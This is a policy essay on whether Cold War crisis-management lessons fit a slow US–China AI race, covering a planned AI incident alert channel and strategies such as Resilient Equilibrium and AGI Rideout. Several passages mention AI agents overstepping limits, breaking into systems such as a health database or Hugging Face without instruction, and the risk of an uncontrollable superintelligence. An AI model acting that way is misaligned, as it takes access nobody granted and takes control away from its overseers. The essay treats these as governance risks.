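The political scientist Alexander George compared Cold War confrontations and drew up rules for leaders trying to get through a crisis without war. He advised them to keep civilian control over military moves, build pauses into those moves, and leave the opponent a way out that protects its basic interests. Other writers have added less cautious advice, such as showing resolve early. All of this advice comes from confrontations with a clear dispute and two governments in charge, and an AI race often has neither. Of seven well-known lessons, two still hold, four need something that governments haven't built yet, and one no longer applies.

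| Lesson | What it depends on | Verdict for a slow AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a direct channel open | The sender knows what happened, and the message gets through | Holds |
| Leave the rival a way to retreat without humiliation | The rival can present restraint as its own choice | Holds |
| Trade concessions, in secret if need be | Each side can deliver its part and check the other's | Holds for open trades once there is an observer; secret trades mostly fail |
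| Slow events to gain time for thought | Leaders set the pace | Holds once governments have authority over firms |
| Keep control of those who act in your name | A working chain of command | Holds once governments have authority over firms |
| Show resolve early | The rival knows which acts will bring a response | Holds once there is an agreed threshold |
| Raise the shared risk until the other side yields | Both sides see the danger, and yielding ends it | Fails |

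### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China are already trying to apply the first lesson to AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, 2026, and said afterwards that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). When President Xi visited Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to open an incident channel, hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

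Neither government has said who will staff the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements also did not specify what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The best clue to who is in charge comes from a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, who placed the September AI talks under the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). It helps that economic officials meet often and can reach their presidents, but they are not the people who would investigate a cyberattack, and a tariff dispute could interrupt their work on AI.

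The trigger is just as unclear. Bessent spoke in September of incidents that could affect national security, and in November of serious incidents involving either country's models. An AI agent that entered a Chinese health database without being told to and did little damage might count as a serious incident without threatening national security.

In a speech released on November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss keeping human judgement in command, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that he gave no start date for the planned alert channel. When Xi and President Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for closer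 coordination against AI security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global AI rules at the same summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### What the 1963 hotline could do

Reporters have compared the new channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow ordinary diplomacy was. According to Lawfare, the Soviet embassy in Washington depended on a telegraph company's messenger to collect its cables. One of Khrushchev's most important letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy.

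The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement on June 20, 1963, and the line opened ten weeks later. It carried typed messages, because leaders speaking through interpreters might blurt something out or misunderstand each other. Crews staffed it around the clock and tested it every hour. It needed no defined trigger beyond an emergency, since the two leaders would decide for themselves when to use it.

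The hotline between Washington and Moscow first proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the scene. He used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were going only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet leaders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

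An AI incident channel has a similar purpose but is harder to use, because Johnson knew what his aircraft were doing, while an American official may not know what an AI company's agents have done, and the company may not know either. The arrangements for routine notices are therefore closer Cold War parallels. Under a 1971 agreement, each superpower had to tell the other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to exchange notices such as warnings of missile tests. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses the centres as a model for the AI channel. The centres worked from written lists of what each side had to report, and no such list exists for AI.

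### When an alert is worth believing

Suppose Chinese officials discover an intrusion from American computers. They think there is a 30% chance it was a deliberate attack and a 70% chance it was an accident. The officials also expect that half of attackers would send a false alert to buy time. The value of a real alert then depends on how many accidents Washington reports promptly.

| Share of accidents that Washington reports in time | Chance of an attack if an alert arrives | Chance of an attack if none arrives |
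|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 19% | 68% |
| 100% | 18% | 100% |

If Washington reports only half of all accidents, Beijing learns nothing from an alert. If it reports nearly all of them, an alert is reassuring, but Beijing could mistake a single unreported accident for an attack. Washington can report only what it learns from the companies, and the Australian government did not hear about the Medicare break-in for three months. Requiring companies to report accidents to their own government within hours would therefore improve the channel more than better equipment would.

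China's record with earlier channels is the strongest argument against relying on one. The two countries announced a secure line between their presidents in April 1998 and agreed on one between their defence ministries in February 2008, according to War on the Rocks. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recounts that American calls went unanswered in 1999, after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided. China left the defence line, which requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, unused during disputes in 2022 and 2023.

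The Belgrade case is the most worrying precedent. The US government said it had hit the embassy by mistake, and many people in China never believed it. It would give the same explanation after an AI accident. There is also little evidence from elsewhere that hotlines prevent wars. *call me maybe hotlines and global catastrophic risk*, a short review of the subject, finds the reasoning behind them clear but their effectiveness highly uncertain.

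The lesson still holds despite these objections, because a channel takes little effort to maintain and could matter a great deal in a rare case. China's record is a reason to use written notices, which arrive even if the recipient won't pick up the phone. Routine use would help too. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, point to the two countries' 1998 agreement on military safety at sea and argue that such talks last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. Talks on all the "risks and benefits" of AI are broad, so the incident channel would be safer with its own staff and timetable.

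### A way out for the side that falls behind

In a June 1963 speech, Kennedy said that nuclear powers must avoid confrontations that force an adversary to choose between a humiliating retreat and nuclear war. George's advice to leave a rival a way out makes the same point, and it assumes that the rival can present its restraint as something other than surrender.

Backing down without losing face is easier in a slow race than in a crisis. Khrushchev had to withdraw his missiles publicly, but a government can slow an AI project without anyone outside noticing, and a company can attribute a delay to costs or safety tests. The September agreement also let both sides save face. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese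 text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses "AI".

A state in a race fears humiliation, but it also fears what will happen to it if it comes second. The RAND model of a race to AGI shows how much the second fear matters. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, being first was worth 100 and being second 20, and accelerating alone brought a gain of 16 and a loss of 10. If being second were worth 60, the gain would be only (0.5 − 0.3) × (100 − 60), or 8. That is less than the loss, so the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a coordination game in which mutual restraint is stable.

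In a slow race, giving a rival a way out thus means making second place tolerable. The likely winner could offer access to its models, a share of the profits or a promise not to use its lead for coercion. But it may have no reason to keep such a promise once it has won, a problem that Powell's work on preventive war explains. Benefits that start before the race is decided, such as access to chips or models, are more credible, but they also strengthen the runner-up, so the leader will be reluctant to grant them. The lesson still holds, but a government will find it harder to protect its rival's position than to spare its rival's pride.

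### Trading concessions

Kennedy's secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey is the standard example of a hidden concession. The political scientist Shuhei Kurizaki used a formal model to show that privacy can make it easier for a threatened leader to give way without political damage at home. Such bargains work if a few people can deliver what they promise and the other side can check that they have.

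Chips are the obvious thing for the United States to trade, because China wants them and a president can change the export rules. But Washington left chip controls out of the September AI talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the chip dispute remained open after the Shenzhen meeting. A day later, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to better relations.

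China could offer limits on its largest training runs in return, but the United States would be taking the greater risk, because it cannot take back a chip it has sold and China could drop a limit overnight. Trading in instalments would reduce that risk. If Washington released chips in ten batches, with an inspection before each, it would lose one batch to a broken promise instead of the whole supply. This works only if inspectors can see what Chinese data centres are doing, so the lesson applies only once that monitoring is in place.

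The lesson about secrecy applies poorly to a slow AI race. Few people had to know about Kennedy's offer, but a secret limit on frontier training would need the cooperation of several companies with thousands of employees, many of whom have argued publicly about AI policy. Nvidia, Meta and Google's parent company also have to tell shareholders about anything that materially affects their business.

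Governments could still secretly trade concessions on activities that they alone control. An American president might slow a classified military project or order spies to stay out of Chinese laboratories. These would be real concessions that few people would need to know about. But the other side would have trouble confirming them, so they would work better as a supplement to an open agreement than as a replacement for one.

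### Gaining time to think

George wanted leaders to build pauses into a crisis so that each side could understand what the other had done. In his memoir of the October 1962 Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy similarly believed that the president's advisers would have chosen a much more dangerous course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

Leaders in a slow race have years to think, but they could still run short of time during an incident. In September, a group of American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, leaving leaders only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). Nobody can create a pause once such an event has begun, so governments would have to prepare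 one in advance, for example by keeping AI out of systems that could launch weapons without a human decision.

Slowing the race itself is a different task because companies set the pace. The lesson therefore depends on the government's authority over them, and an American president would probably need a new law to make them pause.

Sedensky reports that Trump objects that slowing down would help China catch up. Delay had drawbacks in 1962 too, but Kennedy accepted them because a bad decision could have done much more harm. By the same reasoning, a short pause in AI development is much easier to defend than an open-ended one.

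A less familiar problem is that governments may not use the time a pause gives them. They could keep debating until an outside event forces a decision, as Americans debated NSC-68 until the Korean War settled the question. They would achieve more if they announced in advance what they wanted from a pause, such as the results of particular tests.

### Control over companies and their agents

George's first rule was that political leaders must control what their forces do. The shooting down of the U-2 over Cuba showed the danger of officers acting on their own. The rule depends on a chain of command in which leaders can expect people to follow their orders.

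The chain of command is longer and weaker in the AI race than in a crisis standoff. Governments do not command the companies, and the companies do not fully control their agents, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Both governments accept the principle of human control. Xi wants AI to remain under human control, and Bessent wants human judgement in command. But these phrases leave open which human should be in control and what happens when a company's managers and its government disagree.

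International law offers little help here because a state is generally responsible for a private company's actions only if it directed or controlled them. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington could truthfully say that it had not ordered the intrusion. Beijing might reply that Washington could have prevented it. The lesson therefore holds once governments can inspect labs, order them to stop dangerous work and require prompt reports of accidents.

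More authority could also make accidents more dangerous. While companies act independently, a foreign government can treat their mistakes as private wrongdoing. If Washington licensed every large training run, Beijing would have better reason to regard each accident as Washington's responsibility. Separating the power to stop a company from the power to direct it would partly answer this serious objection. Aviation regulators can ground an airline's planes, but people don't assume that they choose its routes. The distinction would help Chinese companies less, because foreigners already suspect that Beijing directs them.

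### Showing resolve

The advice to show resolve early comes largely from the 1930s, when Britain and France gave way to Hitler several times before going to war. Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a state's reputation for standing firm is one of the few things worth fighting for. Later researchers disagree about how much reputation matters. Daryl Press studied several crises and found that leaders judged an opponent's threats by its present power and interests, and paid little attention to whether it had backed down before. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo later found that states were more likely to face new challenges if they had backed down in the past.

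Showing resolve helps only if the rival knows which acts it is meant to deter. Kennedy had warned against offensive weapons in Cuba before he found any. AI has no agreed limit to defend, so governments tend to show resolve by building faster, buying more chips or restricting exports. A rival can see from these moves that the race is serious but not which acts to avoid, and it may respond by speeding up.

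Agreement on a threshold would change this. A prompt, modest penalty for the first small breach would discourage salami tactics and show that someone was watching. In the laboratory games described earlier, players who could respond to a defection almost immediately rarely had to. This resolve is useful from the first day of an agreement, but before then there is little for it to enforce.

Bessent made the best argument on the other side in May, when he said he did not think there would be talks with China about AI if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. On this view, American strength persuaded Beijing to talk, so building faster was a useful show of resolve.

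He may be partly right, but he was defending his own government's policy, and his remark could also mean that Washington would lose its leverage if it fell behind. The history of arms control offers mixed evidence. The United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union when the two agreed to limit nuclear tests in 1963, but serious talks on limiting long-range missiles began only in 1969, when Moscow had nearly caught up. A lead may persuade the weaker side to talk while giving the stronger side less reason to accept limits.

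### Shared risk over several years

Brinkmanship can make a rival give way only if both sides notice the shared danger growing, and if yielding ends it.

Neither condition holds in a slow AI race. Experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, so two governments could look at the same project and see very different risks. Yielding might not end the danger either. When Soviet ships turned back in 1962, the chance of a clash at sea fell at once. If China stopped its largest project because American companies were racing recklessly, those companies' projects would remain.

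A slow race can also build up too much risk because it lasts so long. In the earlier example, a state that was sure its rival would eventually give way should hold on only if the total risk of disaster was below about 18%. A crisis with a 1% risk each day for 13 days has a total risk of 12%, so holding on makes sense. A race with a 1% risk each month passes the limit after 20 months and reaches 30% in three years. Halving the monthly risk would keep the three-year total just within the limit, but such a small danger would put very little pressure on the rival in any one month.

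*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, adds an objection to MAIM that applies to late threats in general. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could use it to block the strike, so the threat would fail.

Defenders of pressure can point to the October 2025 dispute over rare earths and tariffs, which ended in a deal within three weeks. Both countries would have suffered if they had carried out their threats, but the losses would have been economic, each side could estimate them, and each could reverse its measures. This kind of hard bargaining can work in a slow race, but it lacks the uncontrolled danger that defines brinkmanship. Brinkmanship could become effective again if the race produced an acute crisis with a visible threshold, though it would also be most dangerous then.

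### Strategies that don't need the rival to yield

Mazarr proposes a different approach, Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country lasting control over the other. He worries more about a long series of separate dangers, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen, attacks on infrastructure, and models causing harm without anyone's instructions. The break-ins of 2026 fit the last of these dangers.

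His strategy has four elements:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would cooperate against dangers they both fear.
- **Intelligence.** Washington would learn as much as possible about foreign AI progress and about early signs of accidents or misuse.
- **Continued investment.** The United States would keep developing and applying AI so that it never fell decisively behind.
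- **Resilience.** It would protect its data centres, strengthen its computer security and prepare the public and essential services to keep going after an attack.

Mazarr considers resilience most important. He argues that Cold War peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after any first strike, and that MAIM reverses this by making strikes part of the system.

Resilience could prevent an attack. Suppose a rival would gain 40 by stopping an AI project and lose 15 to retaliation whether or not the attack succeeded. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 37.5%. If the project depends on one data centre and a strike has an 80% chance of disabling it, the rival attacks. If there are five centres and any one could carry on alone, the rival has to disable all of them, and the chance of that is only 33%. Attacking is no longer worthwhile, even though nobody has made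 a threat about where the project must stop.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also starts from the Cold War. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and responding afterwards, instead of launching on the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. Their strategy is meant to avoid disaster and keep options open whatever path AI takes, not to win the race or slow it.

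| | Resilient Equilibrium | AGI Rideout |
|---|---|---|
| View of AI progress | Gradual and uneven | Makes no bet on the path |
| What it asks of China | A matching promise not to attack | Nothing |
| Main protection | Resilience across society, with reassurance and intelligence | A resilient AI industry and defences against AI weapons |
| Main weakness | Works less well if progress is sudden | Does not reduce the danger from careless development |

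Both strategies suit a slow race better than brinkmanship does. The United States could start most of the work alone, without agreeing on a red line or judging from a distance how close China is to superintelligence. Rideout is the more robust strategy because it doesn't depend on gradual progress. Mazarr accepts that crossing a single profound threshold could change leaders' calculations, though he believes his strategy would absorb some of the shock.

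Mazarr wants to hide and disperse AI facilities, but he also wants reassurance and better knowledge of what rivals are doing. If China hid and dispersed its own facilities, American intelligence would find it much harder to learn what China was doing. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with their missiles. They put them in hardened silos that satellites could still count, and in 1972 they agreed not to use deliberate concealment to defeat each other's surveillance. Guards, spare capacity and stronger defences would protect data centres while leaving them easier to observe than if they were hidden.

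Defences can also frighten a rival. A system that stops AI-guided missiles might stop ordinary ones too, and Beijing could see it as an attempt to escape Chinese retaliation. Mazarr's promise of restraint is meant to ease such fears, but he admits there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough.

The largest gap concerns loss of control. A country can prepare to survive an attack on its data centres, and perhaps many accidents, but it may not survive a superintelligence that its own companies have built and cannot stop. Mazarr includes work on AI control in his plan for resilience, while Rideout does not try to change the pace of development. Neither strategy removes the pressure on labs to cut corners. To remove it, governments would still need to limit development and have the authority to make companies comply.
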